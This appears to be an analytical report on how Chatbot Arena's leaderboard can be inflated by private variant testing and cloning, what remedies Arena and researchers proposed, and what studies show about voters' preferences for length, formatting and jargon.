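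Old prompts are useful because visitors submit some of them again. The researchers analysed 197,217 single-question conversations that reached Cohere between November 2024 and April 2025. Of the prompts from December, 7.3% appeared again word for word in January, or 9% counting close paraphrases.

To estimate how much such data could help, the researchers trained three copies of a 7-billion-parameter Cohere base model for the same number of steps. The copies differed only in how much of their training data came from Arena battles. The rest came from Cohere's own collection of instructions, multilingual tasks, mathematics and code. Each copy answered the 500 questions in ArenaHard, and OpenAI's GPT-4o judged its answers against those of Llama-3.1-8B, a Meta model of similar size. The researchers also tested the copies on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 academic and professional subjects.

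| Arena share of training data | Win rate on ArenaHard | Correct answers on MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

Most of the gain came from the first 30%. The "112%" in the audit's abstract is the relative increase from 23.5 to 49.9. It doesn't mean the model became twice as good or gained any particular number of Arena points.

LMArena's objection to the small number of questions is weak. With 500 questions, each win rate has a standard error of about 2 percentage points, far too small to explain a 26-point rise. The AI judge is a bigger concern. Arena's battles include many answers from OpenAI's models, so training on them may have taught the model a style that an OpenAI judge likes. Human voters might have given the model a smaller advantage.

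The researchers chose ArenaHard because Arena's own team had published it and its rankings had a 98.6% correlation with those from human votes. LMArena's objection that the test is unrepresentative is slightly at odds with that history. Still, a high correlation across ordinary models doesn't guarantee that the test will predict votes for a model trained on this kind of prompt, since the training may raise the model's test score more than its share of votes.

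The researchers read the flat MMLU scores as a sign that the gains on Arena did not carry over to other tasks. The evidence doesn't support a conclusion that broad, because MMLU tests knowledge by multiple choice, and a model can become much better at conversation without learning any new facts. Open-ended questions from a source other than Arena would have been a better check. The experiment also needed a fourth copy trained on ordinary chatbot conversations from elsewhere, because the comparison data focused on instructions and technical tasks. Without that copy, it's impossible to tell whether the gains depended on Arena's data or whether any conversational data would have produced them.

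Singh, Nan and colleagues later made their claim more precise. The May 2025 abstract describes the 112% gain as "on the arena distribution". The abstract for NeurIPS, the machine learning conference where they presented the work that year, describes it as a gain on ArenaHard, which is what they had measured. They otherwise maintained their criticisms. BetaKit reported that Hooker had answered some of LMArena's criticisms on X and thanked it for engaging, while continuing to call for changes to the site. The team's conference slides still presented the clone test as evidence that withdrawing scores lets developers raise them.

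### The Llama 4 Maverick case

The best-known misleading score on Arena arose because people voted on a different model from the one the public could use. In early April 2025, about three weeks before the audit, Meta released Llama 4, and a model called Maverick went straight to second place. Users were puzzled because Maverick seemed worse than models ranked below it. According to *Researchers Say the Most Popular Tool for Grading AIs Unfairly Favors Meta*, a press report on the audit, the probable explanation was that Meta had given Arena a slightly different version, "optimized for conversationality".

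Arena responded on 8 April in a statement reproduced by Willison (2025). Arena said that Meta should have made it clearer that the entry, Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental, was "a customized model to optimize for human preference", and that Meta's reading of the policy "did not match what we expect from model providers". Arena publicly released more than 2,000 of the model's battles, promised to update its rules, and added the downloadable version of Maverick. TechCrunch reported a few days later that this version had entered the leaderboard in 32nd place.

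A fall of 30 places is far too large to blame on lucky votes. Picking the best of 27 clones with 2,000 votes each adds about 16 points, which would have raised a model about four places if scores were as closely spaced as in Cohere's tests. New votes on the experimental version wouldn't have corrected the ranking, because voters liked that version. The score was misleading because it belonged to a model the public couldn't download. Arena discovered the size of the problem only when it tested the released version separately.

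The episode also weakens Arena's defence, posted on X at the end of the month, that it publishes scores only for models that developers release. Arena had just published a score for a model that Meta had not released, under a name that most readers would take to mean the released model.

Nobody outside Meta and Arena can say whether the experimental version was one of the 27 private variants. Its label suggests that it dates from 26 March, and the researchers found that Meta tested most heavily that month. If it was one of the 27, Meta may have tuned a model for Arena's voters and also used their votes to choose the most successful attempt.

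## Which rules stop repeated testing from paying off?

A developer that tests many variants and releases the top scorer benefits from some luck in that score, but also from finding a model that voters do prefer to most of the others. A good rule would remove the luck and still let developers look for better models. "The Leaderboard Illusion", a 2025 audit of Arena, recommended publishing every variant's score and capping the number of variants. Arena has mostly relied on collecting new votes for the released model instead. Since the Llama 4 episode, it has also tightened its rules on whether the released model matches the tested one.

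The earlier example of 27 variants, in which half of the winner's 31-point lead was luck, shows how these remedies differ.

| Rule | Real lead | Luck in the published score |
|---|---|---|
| No rule | 15.5 points | 15.5 points |
| At most five variants | 9 points | 9 points |
| All 27 scores published | 15.5 points | 15.5 points, but readers can estimate it |
| Only fresh votes counted | 15.5 points | None on average |
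| Released model must match the tested one | 15.5 points | 15.5 points |

A cap of five removes less than half of the luck, and it removes real improvement at the same rate, because the developer has fewer models to choose from. Even a cap of two would leave more than 4 points of luck. The better argument for a cap is fairness, since it stops one company from having 27 tries while another has two. Arena would also have to enforce the cap, but it reaches many private models through the developer's own servers and can't check what they are. The audit's researchers therefore wanted a single limit per company for each launch, regardless of model type or size.

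Publishing every result lets readers correct the winner's score, although the published scores themselves don't change. If the 27 scores have a standard deviation of 15.6 points and each has a standard error of 11, the variances are about 243 and 121. About half of the variation is therefore noise, and readers can halve the winner's lead over the average to correct for it. Readers who know only that 27 variants were tested can work out only that the winner's score is too high by an average of between zero points, if the variants differ enormously, and 22 points, if they are identical. Full disclosure also has a commercial drawback, because rivals would see how a company's unreleased models performed. Some developers would probably respond by testing elsewhere.

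A count of variants is also hard to interpret because ten near-copies can give a developer fewer real chances than ten unrelated models. Yang and Chen (2026), in *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, calculate how many hidden variants there could be before a published lead stops being convincing, given how closely the variants' scores are correlated. They studied tests with answer keys, where similar models tend to miss the same questions. In their scenarios, 27 correlated variants raised the bar for a convincing lead as much as 5 to 19 independent ones would. On an older version of the Open LLM Leaderboard, which ranks models by such tests, the top model's lead would stay convincing with up to 17 hidden variants if every pair had a correlation of at least 0.56. With 27 it would not. But 391 of the 394 leads they checked between neighbouring models on this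 board were unconvincing even with no hidden variants.

Yang and Chen suggest that leaderboards ask each developer for the number of candidates and a record of how it settled the list before seeing any results. The record matters because their calculation doesn't cover developers that build new variants in response to scores.

Of the rules in the table, only counting fresh votes removes the luck and keeps the whole real lead. But it causes delay and requires a lot of volunteer effort. Testing 27 variants at 1,000 votes each takes 27,000 votes, and under this rule none of them would count toward the released model's score.

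The matching rule is aimed at cases like Maverick, where the high score came from a model the public couldn't download. It doesn't stop developers from getting a lucky high score by testing repeatedly, so it has to be combined with one of the other rules.

### Should private testing be allowed at all?

LMArena argued that developers and the public both benefit from early feedback. In the example, the public gets a model that beats the developer's average variant in 52% of battles. The gain is small for one launch but can build up over several rounds of testing. A developer can also try an unusual idea without risking a bad public score.

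However, volunteers supply the votes in pre-release tests while only the developer sees the results, and companies that test more can fit their models more closely to Arena's voters. LMArena's *Celebrating Community Impact* counted more than 300 pre-release tests alongside more than 400 public models. When LMArena moved into paid evaluations, it promised to use the same method for every model, including those awaiting release, with no preferential treatment. That promise covers how Arena measures a model, but a small developer still has fewer variants to submit than Google does.

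Fresh votes remove the luck gained from repeated testing, so that luck is not a reason to ban private testing. The objections about access and about fitting models to voters' preferences are harder to answer. A ban would only partly address them, because developers could still use public results and their own panels of voters.

### What Arena changed

In its reply to the audit, LMArena promised to mark a model's score as "provisional" until the model had received 2,000 more votes after its release, but only if more than ten models had been tested privately in parallel. A developer with ten clones could therefore have avoided the label, even though the best score among ten clones with 2,000 votes each is about 12 points too high on average. With 27 clones, the best score starts about 16 points too high. Adding 2,000 new votes to the 2,000 from testing only halves that excess, so the label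 would have come off too early.

By mid-2025, LMArena's written policy explicitly allowed multiple variants. LMArena also promised to publish a list of retired models, starting on 15 June and kept up from then on, and to share all the votes behind the public leaderboard from 1 July so that others could reproduce it.

The provisional label became a "preliminary" tag. The policy that LMArena (2025) issued on 8 September applies the tag to any model tested anonymously before release, even if its developer tested only one model. That is stricter than the original promise, but LMArena also replaced the figure of 2,000 fresh votes with "enough", so outsiders can't tell when a tag should come off. Arena's changelog shows that the tag was in use by 18 September.

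Arena's policy also does not commit it to discarding the testing votes once the fresh ones arrive. The tag warns readers about the excess, and new votes dilute it, but some of it can remain after the tag is gone. Arena can restrict a score to recent votes. On 12 July 2026, it recalculated the scores of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on four specialised leaderboards using only votes cast since 1 July, and gave no reason in the changelog. If Arena counted only the votes cast since each privately tested model's release, the excess would disappear.

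By the following spring, Arena had added rules for early releases, in which a developer offers a model in Arena's chat before releasing it elsewhere. Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), dated 30 April, requires the developer to commit publicly to a general release within two weeks of the score. The developer must also confirm in writing that the tested model is the same as the one it will release, and give Arena access for at least 30 days. If the developer misses the deadline, ends access early or releases a different model, Arena removes the entry until it can test the model again.

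The version in force in late 2026 keeps these conditions and specifies that the general release must be global. Arena asks for written confirmation only for early releases, but requires 30 days of access for any launched model. The confirmation gives Arena clear grounds for removal, though it doesn't prove that two models are the same. The 30 days give Arena and its visitors time to notice a difference. The April version also let developers choose a system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before each conversation. The current version no longer includes that permission, which removes one way for a model to behave differently on Arena.

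| The audit's recommendation | Arena's policy in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Publish every variant's score and forbid withdrawals | Not adopted for private tests, but developers can't stop a public model's test once it begins |
| Disclose how many variants each developer tested | Not adopted |
| Cap the number of variants | Not adopted; developers may test several, within Arena's capacity |
| Set clear criteria for retiring models | Partly adopted: a public list, with example reasons but no fixed criteria |
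| Sample models more fairly | Partly adopted: usually equal chances for public models, with exceptions |
| Report regularly on tested models and sampling rates | No commitment |

So Arena adopted neither of the recommendations aimed most directly at selection. In mid-2025 it also promised to release all the votes used for the leaderboard, but its current policy commits it to releasing "a fraction of the data".

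### Lottery tickets

A developer can benefit from luck without private testing by publicly entering several copies of one model and taking the credit for whichever ranks highest. In *Strategic Candidacy in Generative AI Arenas*, Hays, Li and colleagues (2026) work out when this helps the developer and propose a way to stop it. They assume that votes follow the Bradley–Terry model exactly, which is generous to Arena's method, and that developers want to come first on some leaderboard, which might cover all models or only those with downloadable weights.

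Each copy of a model gets its own votes, which gives the developer another chance at a lucky score. Hays and colleagues call this the lottery-ticket effect, and it always helps the developer. The copy also competes against the other models, which shifts their scores. This new-competitor effect can help or harm the developer, because a strong copy takes wins from the models it meets, possibly including the original, and a weak copy gives them extra wins.

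Hays and colleagues prove that the new-competitor effect becomes small as votes and models accumulate. If a model has a real but uncertain chance of first place, the extra chance from entering another copy then outweighs any harm from the added competition. With unlimited votes the ranking would be certain, so another copy wouldn't help. In their simplest example, every developer has one equally good model. With ten developers, each has a 10% chance of coming first. If one developer enters five copies, the leaderboard has 14 models and that developer's chance rises to 5 in 14, or 36%.

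A simulation of how much cloning could matter in practice used Arena's published scores on 1 January 2026 as the models' true strengths. It simulated votes for every pair of models, using each leaderboard's average number of votes per pair, and added up to five clones of each model in turn. With one clone, some models rose seven places or more. The largest gains, around eight places on average for some models, came on the Coding, Expert and Multi-turn leaderboards, which had fewer than 30 votes per pair. Gains were much smaller on the main text leaderboard, where pairs had more votes. Models in crowded parts of the ranking gained the most, and those at the very top and bottom gained little.

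A developer can evade clone detection by making a trivial change to a copy so that it no longer looks identical. You-Rank-We-Rank, the mechanism that Hays and colleagues propose, works without identifying clones. Each developer submits a ranking of its own models. Arena calculates scores as usual, then replaces each model's score with the minimum of its own score and the scores of all the models its developer ranked above it, so no model can score higher than one its developer ranked above it.

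Suppose a developer enters three models and ranks them A, B, C before the voting starts:

| Developer's order | Score from votes | Corrected score |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1,480 | 1,480 |
| B | 1,495 | 1,480 |
| C | 1,470 | 1,470 |

B scored higher than A, which contradicts the developer's ranking, so B drops to 1,480. C was already below both and keeps its score. Under the usual method, the developer's best score would be 1,495, which is 15 points too high if the three models are clones with a true strength of 1,480. The best score among three clones with 1,000 votes each is about 9 points too high on average. After the correction, the developer's best score is always that of the model it ranked first. The developer chose that model before seeing the votes, so the score is as likely to be too low as too high.

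If B really is the best of the three, the correction wrongly lowers its score by 15 points. A variant of the method therefore lowers the score only when the two models' confidence intervals overlap. At 1,000 votes each, with margins of 22 points, Arena would still lower B's score. At about 20,000 votes, the margins would be about 5 points, the intervals would no longer overlap, and B would keep its score.

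Hays and colleagues prove that, with enough votes and enough models, a developer can gain at most a small amount compared with entering each distinct model once, however it ranks its models. The bound on this gain shrinks with the square root of the number of votes per pair, so halving it takes four times as many votes. If developers also rank their models correctly, the largest error in the scores can't increase.

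In the simulations, cloning under You-Rank-We-Rank gained almost nothing on average, though the new-competitor effect still moved some models up by around two places. The resulting rankings were also closer to the true order than Arena's usual ones, often by tens of swaps between neighbouring models. This advantage disappeared only when the developers' own rankings had about as many pairs in the wrong order as there were models.

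The proof assumes that all voters share the same underlying preferences, that every pair gets the same number of votes, that the gaps in strength stay within a fixed limit, and that all models enter at the same time. The last assumption is the biggest problem for Arena, where new models arrive every week. A developer could enter one copy, check the result, then enter another and put it at the top of its list, repeating this until a copy scored well by chance. Arena would need a rule against revising the list, or some other protection against successive entries.

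Developers may also have a reason to submit a false ranking. For example, a company with a strong closed model and a slightly weaker open one might have no hope of leading the overall board but some chance of leading among open models. If it ranks the closed model first, an unlucky low score for that model will also lower the open model's score, so it is safer to rank the open model first. Hays and colleagues show that correcting the scores separately on each leaderboard removes this incentive, but two models could then appear in opposite orders on different boards.

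You-Rank-We-Rank would stop a developer from gaining by entering public clones, but it doesn't address a company that tests 27 variants privately and enters only the winner. That case still requires fresh votes. Hays and colleagues see private testing as useful here, because developers need to know which of their models is best, and comparing a handful of models takes far fewer votes than ranking hundreds. Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues (2026) found in *Leaderboard Hacking* that adding copies of other models could also raise a chosen model, typically by one to seven places and by 15 at most.

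### Can statistics correct the winner's score?

Even if every developer enters one model once, the model that comes first on a leaderboard has probably had some luck. In *SOTA or Luck?*, Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026) estimate how much luck added to the top score and subtract it. (SOTA stands for "state of the art", the best result so far.) Their main example is SWE-bench Verified, which tests AI systems on 500 software engineering tasks. Their data included 173 entries, two of which tied for first by solving 79.2% of the tasks.

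The method treats the 500 tasks as a stand-in for all the tasks the benchmark might have used. A computer draws 268 of them at random, allowing repeats, and ranks the 173 entries on that draw. It records how far the top entry's score on the draw exceeds its score on all 500 tasks. After 5,000 draws, it averages these differences and multiplies the average by √(268/500), or 0.73, because chance affects scores less on a 500-task test than on a 268-task one. The result is the estimated excess in the first-place score, and the same steps give an estimate for every other position.

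The draws are deliberately smaller than the benchmark's full set of tasks. The small gaps between the leading entries are partly luck, and in full-sized draws they would be about as large as the noise being studied. Smaller draws are noisier, so closely matched entries change places about as often as they would if they were truly equal.

For the two leaders, the estimated excess was 0.9 percentage points, and subtracting it lowered their score to 78.3%. The record on this benchmark rose 13 times during 2025, and seven of those rises were smaller than 0.9 points. Another 11 entries were too close to separate from the two leaders. Across 14 benchmarks, the corrections for first place ranged from 0.09 to 3.86 points. The largest was on a test of instruction following with only 50 tasks.

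Xu and colleagues checked the method by ranking models on half of a benchmark's tasks and scoring the models again on the other half. Over 200 random splits per benchmark, the correction reduced the average error in the top score from 2.38 points to 0.73. In simulations with known true scores, it reduced the winner's average excess over its true score from 1.41 points to 0.21. Xu and colleagues warn that the method can overcorrect when the true differences between models are about as large as the noise.

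The general idea applies to Arena, but the calculation can't be reused unchanged. On SWE-bench every entry attempts every task, so one draw of tasks gives a fair new comparison of all entries. An Arena battle involves only two models. Arena could draw a sample of battles and refit the Bradley–Terry model, but some models have 4,000 votes and others nearly 200,000, so no single scaling factor like the 0.73 above would work. A fixed correction for first place would also be wrong for many of the models that might rank there, since a new model in first place has probably had more luck than one with a long record.

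A more basic limit is that the method can only resample the votes it has. If Arena holds votes for 27 variants but publishes them for only one, an outsider who resamples the public data can't correct for the luck involved in choosing that variant. Xu and colleagues list selective reporting and adaptive submissions among the biases their method doesn't cover. Arena could run a version that included the private variants, but anyone else would need the disclosure that the audit asked for.

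### Telling developers less

An older approach limits what a developer learns from each test. In 2015 Avrim Blum and Moritz Hardt proposed the Ladder, an algorithm for machine learning competitions where teams repeatedly submit to the same hidden test. A team sees a new score, rounded to the nearest multiple of a set step, only if it beats the team's previous best by more than that step. Otherwise the Ladder returns the previous best. With a step of 10 points on Arena's scale, if four variants scored 1,480, 1,484, 1,478 and 1,493, the Ladder would return 1,480, 1,480, 1,480 and 1,490. The developer would learn that the fourth was better, but couldn't use noise in the scores to choose among the first three.

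Cynthia Dwork and colleagues published a related idea, the reusable holdout, in the same year. An analyst works freely on one set of data, and an algorithm checks each finding against a second set that the analyst never sees. If the two roughly agree, the analyst learns nothing new from the hidden data. If they disagree, the analyst gets the result from the hidden data with random noise added. Both methods let people reuse the same test data many times before their choices start to fit chance patterns in it.

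Arena does almost the opposite of the Ladder. It gives developers the score of each private test and shares conversations with them specifically to help them improve their models. Arena has less need to ration information than a competition with one fixed test set, because it keeps collecting new votes. But the Ladder also slows down anyone trying to learn a test's quirks, which new votes from the same crowd don't do.

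### Testing without voters

All these rules rest on the assumption that comparing variants uses up human votes. According to Arena's *Product Changelog*, Arena launched AutoEval on 30 July 2026. AutoEval replaces the voters for a new model with a reward model, an AI system that Arena trained on millions of past votes to predict which answer people will prefer. The new model answers real prompts from battles, and the reward model scores each answer and another model's answer to the same prompt. AutoEval converts the difference between the two scores into a probability that people would prefer the new model's answer. Arena adds these predicted votes to the human votes on other models and runs its usual calculation. AutoEval produces a ranking in less than an hour.

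To test AutoEval, Arena trained a reward model on data up to the end of April 2026 and used it to predict scores for models released later. The predicted ranking correlated with the ranking from human votes at above 0.98. In a test with more than 40 models, AutoEval picked the better of two models over 90% of the time when they were more than 10 points apart, and every time when they were more than 15 points apart. Arena labels the predicted scores "AutoEval" and updates them once enough people have voted.

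Arena suggests using AutoEval to shortlist models from a large pool before a full evaluation. It hasn't specified whether developers can do this with unreleased variants, but a developer with enough vote data could train a similar reward model of its own. A cap on private tests would then have little effect, since the developer could screen hundreds of variants and submit only the best one. A published count of private tests would also be uninformative, because it would leave out the variants screened this way.

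Screening this way would reduce the role of luck in the final score, because every human vote on the chosen variant would be cast after the selection. But the reward model also makes mistakes, and these are more persistent than random error. If it overrates a certain kind of answer, it will do so again on new prompts, so a variant that benefits will keep scoring well on AutoEval, and the mistake won't show until people vote.

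The larger effect is on how closely models can fit voters' preferences. Suppose AutoEval predicted votes perfectly, and a developer used it to choose among 1,000 variants whose true strengths had a spread of 11 points. The winner would lead the average variant by about 36 points, compared with a real lead of 15.5 points from testing 27 variants at 1,000 votes each. Because none of the 36 points would be luck, the lead would remain even if the developer released exactly the model it tested and Arena counted only fresh votes. If half of the variance in strength came from voters' tastes and half from quality, 18 of those points would reflect taste.

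## Do people vote for longer and more formatted answers?

In ordinary votes, longer and more formatted answers usually win. When researchers hold content roughly equal, people still prefer more structured answers, but they tend to prefer shorter ones.

The concern about length began among researchers who train models on human votes. In *A Long Way to Go* (2023), Singhal and colleagues reported that an answer's length correlated with people's preference for it in the datasets used for training. If people like length for its own sake, a developer can win votes by making a model wordier, but no correction is needed if the longer answers are better.

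### Votes on ordinary answers

*BA-DPO* (Ferrara, Rumi and Bonchi, 2026) analysed MultiPref, a public dataset of 10,461 pairs of AI answers. Two crowd workers and two experts judged each pair, and 227 people took part. Ties made up 26% of the judgements, and excluding them leaves 30,847.

People chose the longer answer 73% of the time when it had at least 1.5 times as many words as the other, which corresponds to a lead of about 170 Arena points. Answers containing Markdown, the code that produces headings, bullet points and bold text, also won about 73% of the time against answers without it. The analysis treats a single bold word the same as a page of headings and lists, so it can't show which kind of formatting voters liked.

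Longer answers won more often, but how much longer they were made little difference. Answers at least 1.25 times as long as the alternative won 71% of the time, and those at least three times as long won 74%. The gap should be much larger if voters simply rewarded every extra word.

Advantages of this size could matter on a leaderboard where scores are close. In MultiPref, about 26% of judgements compared an answer that had Markdown with one that didn't. Suppose two models are equally good, but one is always the formatted side of those comparisons and wins 73% of them. It would win 56% of all battles, a lead of about 42 points, while the top two models on Arena's November leaderboard were 7 points apart. This example assumes that formatting itself causes the whole advantage, which is doubtful because the figures are correlations. A longer answer may win because it covers more of the question,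 and a formatted answer may win because the models that format heavily are also stronger.

Whatever the reason people prefer longer answers, models trained on their votes learn to write them. Ferrara and colleagues trained a small Qwen model on MultiPref with direct preference optimisation, a standard method that makes a model more likely to produce the kind of answer people chose. Its answers grew by a third, from 289 to 385 tokens (words or pieces of words). The share of answers with Markdown rose only from 58% to 62%, which is within the random variation between training runs.

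### Do some voters like length more than others?

MultiPref records which annotator made each judgement, so it is possible to compare individuals. Ferrara and colleagues extend the Bradley–Terry model by giving each annotator k a number θ for how strongly that person favours long answers:

log-odds that k prefers A to B = (q_A − q_B) + θ_k × (L_A − L_B)

Here q is the quality of an answer, and L is 1 if the answer is much longer than its rival and 0 otherwise. If the annotators have enough pairs in common, the votes determine the differences between their θ values, but not the average θ.

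Suppose Ann picks the longer answer in 80% of pairs and Ben picks it in 60% of the same pairs. In log-odds these are 1.39 and 0.41, so Ann favours length by 0.98 more than Ben does, or about 170 Arena points. Ben may be neutral, in which case the longer answers are somewhat better and Ann overrates them. Ann may instead be neutral and Ben biased against length. Or the answers may be equally good and both people biased towards length. All three explanations predict the same votes, so collecting more votes of the same kind wouldn't help to choose between them.

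MultiPref's figures for individual annotators are also imprecise. The average annotator made about 136 judgements that weren't ties, and in about 80 of these one answer was much longer. An annotator whose true rate of choosing the longer answer is 73% could easily score anywhere from 63% to 83% on 80 pairs, so two annotators who score 66% and 80% may have the same true rate.

Some indirect evidence suggests that the preference for longer answers is widespread. Ferrara and colleagues trained a model with a method that gives extra weight to the annotators whose votes the model predicts worst. If a large group of annotators had disliked long answers, the model's answers should have become shorter, but they stayed about the same length, at 390 tokens. However, the method isn't very sensitive. In a separate test with simulated annotators, a third of them leaned against a feature that the rest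 favoured, and the method removed only 11% to 18% of the model's shift towards that feature. MultiPref's annotators could therefore include a sizeable minority who prefer short answers.

### Same content, different style

To find out whether people like length or formatting for its own sake, researchers need pairs of answers that differ in little else. Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, made such pairs by rewriting. For their tests of length, structure and jargon, they took 100 one-sentence English questions from Arena and had OpenAI's GPT-4o answer them. For the length test, GPT-4o then lengthened each answer, with an instruction to change nothing else, and shortened the long version again. People compared these two rewrites without seeing the original, so any quirks from rewriting should appear in both.

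The judges were fluent English speakers in the United States and Britain, recruited through Prolific, a website for paid studies. Each feature had 300 participants. Three people judged each pair, and the majority decided the result. Each person chose one answer or a tie and wrote a short reason. Bharadwaj and colleagues also ran four reward models, the kind of AI system behind Arena's AutoEval, on the same kinds of pairs.

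| Version with more of the feature | How often people chose it | How often reward models chose it |
|---|---|---|
| Longer | 33.7% | 60.1% |
| More structured, for example with lists | about 89.5% | 89.5% |
| More jargon | 20.9% | 47.5% |

The percentages for people leave out ties and three-way splits, so each is based on about 90 pairs. The margins of error are about ±10 percentage points for length, ±6 for structure and ±8 for jargon, so all three results are clearly different from an even split.

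The preference for shorter answers was probably mild. Based on the published agreement rates, all three judges made the same choice in only about 16% of the length pairs, compared with 42% of the structure pairs. Three judges choosing at random between two answers would all agree 25% of the time, though the option to call a tie makes full agreement rarer. Majority voting also exaggerates small preferences. If each judge picks the shorter answer 61% of the time, the majority picks it 66% of the time. By the same calculation, individual judges picked the structured answer about 80% of the time, so their preference for structure was much stronger.

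Judges in the length experiment may have objected to clumsy prose rather than to length. In Bharadwaj and colleagues' example, a plain 10-word sentence about exercise becomes a 41-word one containing phrases such as "muscular fortification". The longer version adds a little information, including a recommended 30 minutes a day, but reads much worse. The experiment shows that people don't reward padding, but it doesn't show that they prefer short answers in general.

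For the structure test, the paper prints the instruction for removing flattery where the instruction for removing structure should be. This is most likely a copying error in the paper, because using the flattery instruction would have left both answers equally structured, and such a pair would be unlikely to produce a result as lopsided as 89.5%. The judges were also told to pay close attention to "content and formatting", which may have made layout matter more to them than to a casual voter.

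The jargon result shows that a correlation can mislead. Bharadwaj and colleagues also examined 2,500 pairs from a dataset used to train reward models. Where only one answer contained jargon, annotators had chosen that answer 54.4% of the time. When the content was held roughly equal, they chose the answer with jargon only 20.9% of the time. This is probably because technical language in ordinary data tends to appear in better-informed answers, which people choose despite the language. Annotators favoured structured answers in both cases, 65.5% of the time in the ordinary data and about 89.5% in the experiment.

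### AI judges like length more than people do

Many studies of length bias use AI judges instead of people, so they can't establish what people like. As the 60.1% in the table shows, reward models favoured the longer version of padded answers, while people given the same kind of answers favoured the shorter one.

The same difference appears with answers that nobody rewrote. *LFQA-HP-1M* (Jahan, Iqbal and Ray Choudhury, 2026) collected 1.3 million human choices between pairs of detailed answers to questions. It also tested three AI models on predicting the choices in a test sample, and each was right 68% or 69% of the time. In 248 of the 419 cases where GPT-4o disagreed with people (59%), GPT-4o chose the longer answer and people chose the shorter one. The same was true of 57% of the 432 disagreements for Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and 54% of those for Meta's Llama 4 Scout, though 54% is close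 enough to half to be chance.

These figures show only that two of the three models chose the longer answer more often than people did. They leave out every case where the human and the AI agreed, so they don't show that people usually prefer shorter answers. The people also differed from Arena's voters. About 70% of the sample came from Reddit and Stack Exchange, where people wrote the answers and the preferred answer was the one readers scored higher.

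Reward models differ in how much they rely on length. Oprea and Bâra (2026), in *Preference learning in shades of gray*, found that length and similar features had weak effects on their own in reward models trained on a dataset from Anthropic, though combinations of features mattered more. So a result from one AI judge may not hold for another, let alone for people.

### When voters choose the shorter answer

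Arena's records contain many votes for the shorter answer. In *BIASREDUCER*, Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026) searched a public set of about 140,000 Arena votes for battles in which the losing answer was at least 1.3 times as long as the winner and had at least as much formatting. They kept only English conversations with a single question, no code and a clear winner, and drew 1,000 battles from these.

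Five reward models agreed with these voters only 32.8% of the time on average. Their scores ranged from 20.3% to 50.7%, so even the best did about as well as chance. Liu and colleagues deliberately collected votes for the shorter answer, so their sample can't show how common such votes are. This selection also makes the reward models look worse than they are, because some of the 1,000 votes must have been careless, and in those cases a model that chose the longer answer may have been right. The sample does show that Arena's voters sometimes pick the shorter answer.

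Jahan and colleagues scored answers on nine qualities and used logistic regression to see which scores best predicted people's choices. Coherence, or how logically an answer is organised, had the largest weight (0.59), followed by completeness (0.41). Conciseness had a smaller positive weight (0.17). So people seem to want an answer that covers the question in a sensible order without wasting words. This may help explain when longer answers win, since they are often more complete but lose some of that advantage if they ramble. The weights are only a rough guide, because an AI model scored coherence and completeness, and the regression predicted just 68% of choices correctly.

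### Emojis and a cheerful tone

The evidence on emojis and cheerful tone is much weaker. compar:IA, a French government website similar to Arena, had collected more than 250,000 votes by February 2026. Termignon, Zilinskas and colleagues (2026), in *compar:IA*, warn that voters there may favour answers with more emojis or a more conversational style even when the information is no better, and also mention length and confidence. They don't test whether this bias exists or measure its size.

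The Llama 4 Maverick episode fits their suggestion, since the version tuned for conversation ranked far above the released one. But the two versions may have differed in many ways, so we can't attribute the gap to tone. A proper test would take one set of answers, add or remove emojis and friendly phrases, and ask people to choose between the versions. Tone would need to be tested separately from emojis, because a model can be cheerful without them.

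### Why might length and formatting win votes?

One explanation is that longer answers often contain more true and useful content. Suppose someone asks why their bread didn't rise. A short answer mentions only old yeast, while a longer one also mentions a cold kitchen and too much salt. If the kitchen was cold, only the longer answer solves the problem. The weight on completeness in the regression by Jahan and colleagues supports this explanation. So does the experiment by Bharadwaj and colleagues, in which longer answers lost their advantage when the extra words added little information.

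People may also treat length as a sign of effort. This makes some sense for human writers, who need more time to write a long, careful answer, but less for a chatbot, which can produce another three paragraphs in seconds. Voters who can't judge the content may still rely on length.

Formatting probably helps an answer win votes because headings and lists let readers find the relevant part quickly and compare two answers point by point. This would explain why people preferred structure so strongly even when the content was the same. Formatting could also help a wrong answer, since false claims in a list are as easy to scan as true ones.

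Lack of time could strengthen all of these effects. At about 240 words a minute, reading two 400-word answers takes more than three minutes, and checking their facts takes longer. Termignon and colleagues suspect that some visitors vote without reading both answers carefully and go by length, tone or formatting. The judges on Prolific, who had to give written reasons, preferred the shorter answers. Careful reading may have made length less attractive to them, but they also saw padded answers instead of ordinary long ones. To separate the two explanations, researchers could show the same pairs to one group with a 20-second limit and to another with no limit.

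### When is a style preference a bias?

The main objection to calling these preferences bias is that detail and layout often help the reader. Someone cooking from a recipe needs numbered steps, and someone comparing three phone contracts is better off with a table than a page of prose. In such cases, people who vote for the better layout are choosing the better answer. An evaluation that ignored layout would reward models that are harder to use.

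The votes alone can't answer this objection because, as the example of Ann and Ben shows, a preference that all voters share looks exactly like a real difference in quality. Ferrara and colleagues conclude that someone has to decide from outside the data how much of the shared preference to count as bias. They suggest that a small set of judgements from people known to be unbiased could settle this, although such people may be difficult to find.

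A preference for a feature can be treated as a bias if people still choose the feature when the content is equal, and the feature does nothing for the evaluation's stated aim. If the preference disappears when the content is equal, people were probably choosing the content. If it remains but the feature serves the aim, the feature is part of the quality being measured.

The preference for structure passes the first part of the test, so whether it is a bias depends on the aim of the evaluation. It isn't a bias if the aim is to find which chatbot gives the easiest instructions to follow, but it is if a law firm wants to know which model describes court rulings most accurately, because bullet points don't make a description more accurate. Similarly, the preference for plain language is reasonable in an evaluation of explanations for the general public, but it could mislead a team choosing a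 model for specialists, who may need the exact technical terms.

Length is harder to classify. People chose longer answers in MultiPref but rejected padding in the experiment, which suggests that they mostly wanted the extra content. However, a hurried voter may assume, without checking, that a longer answer contains more. An experiment that used only careful judges would miss this bias because they would notice the padding. The test therefore needs the same kind of voters and the same conditions as the evaluation. For Arena, that would mean showing visitors pairs of answers with equal content during ordinary battles, without telling them that these pairs are special.

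## Do people reward confidence and agreement over correctness?

People sometimes reward confidence and agreement over correctness. Experiments show that confident wording makes people miss errors, but there is less evidence that confident wording alone wins votes. People also tend to prefer answers that agree with them, though the effect is modest and some of that agreement is deserved.

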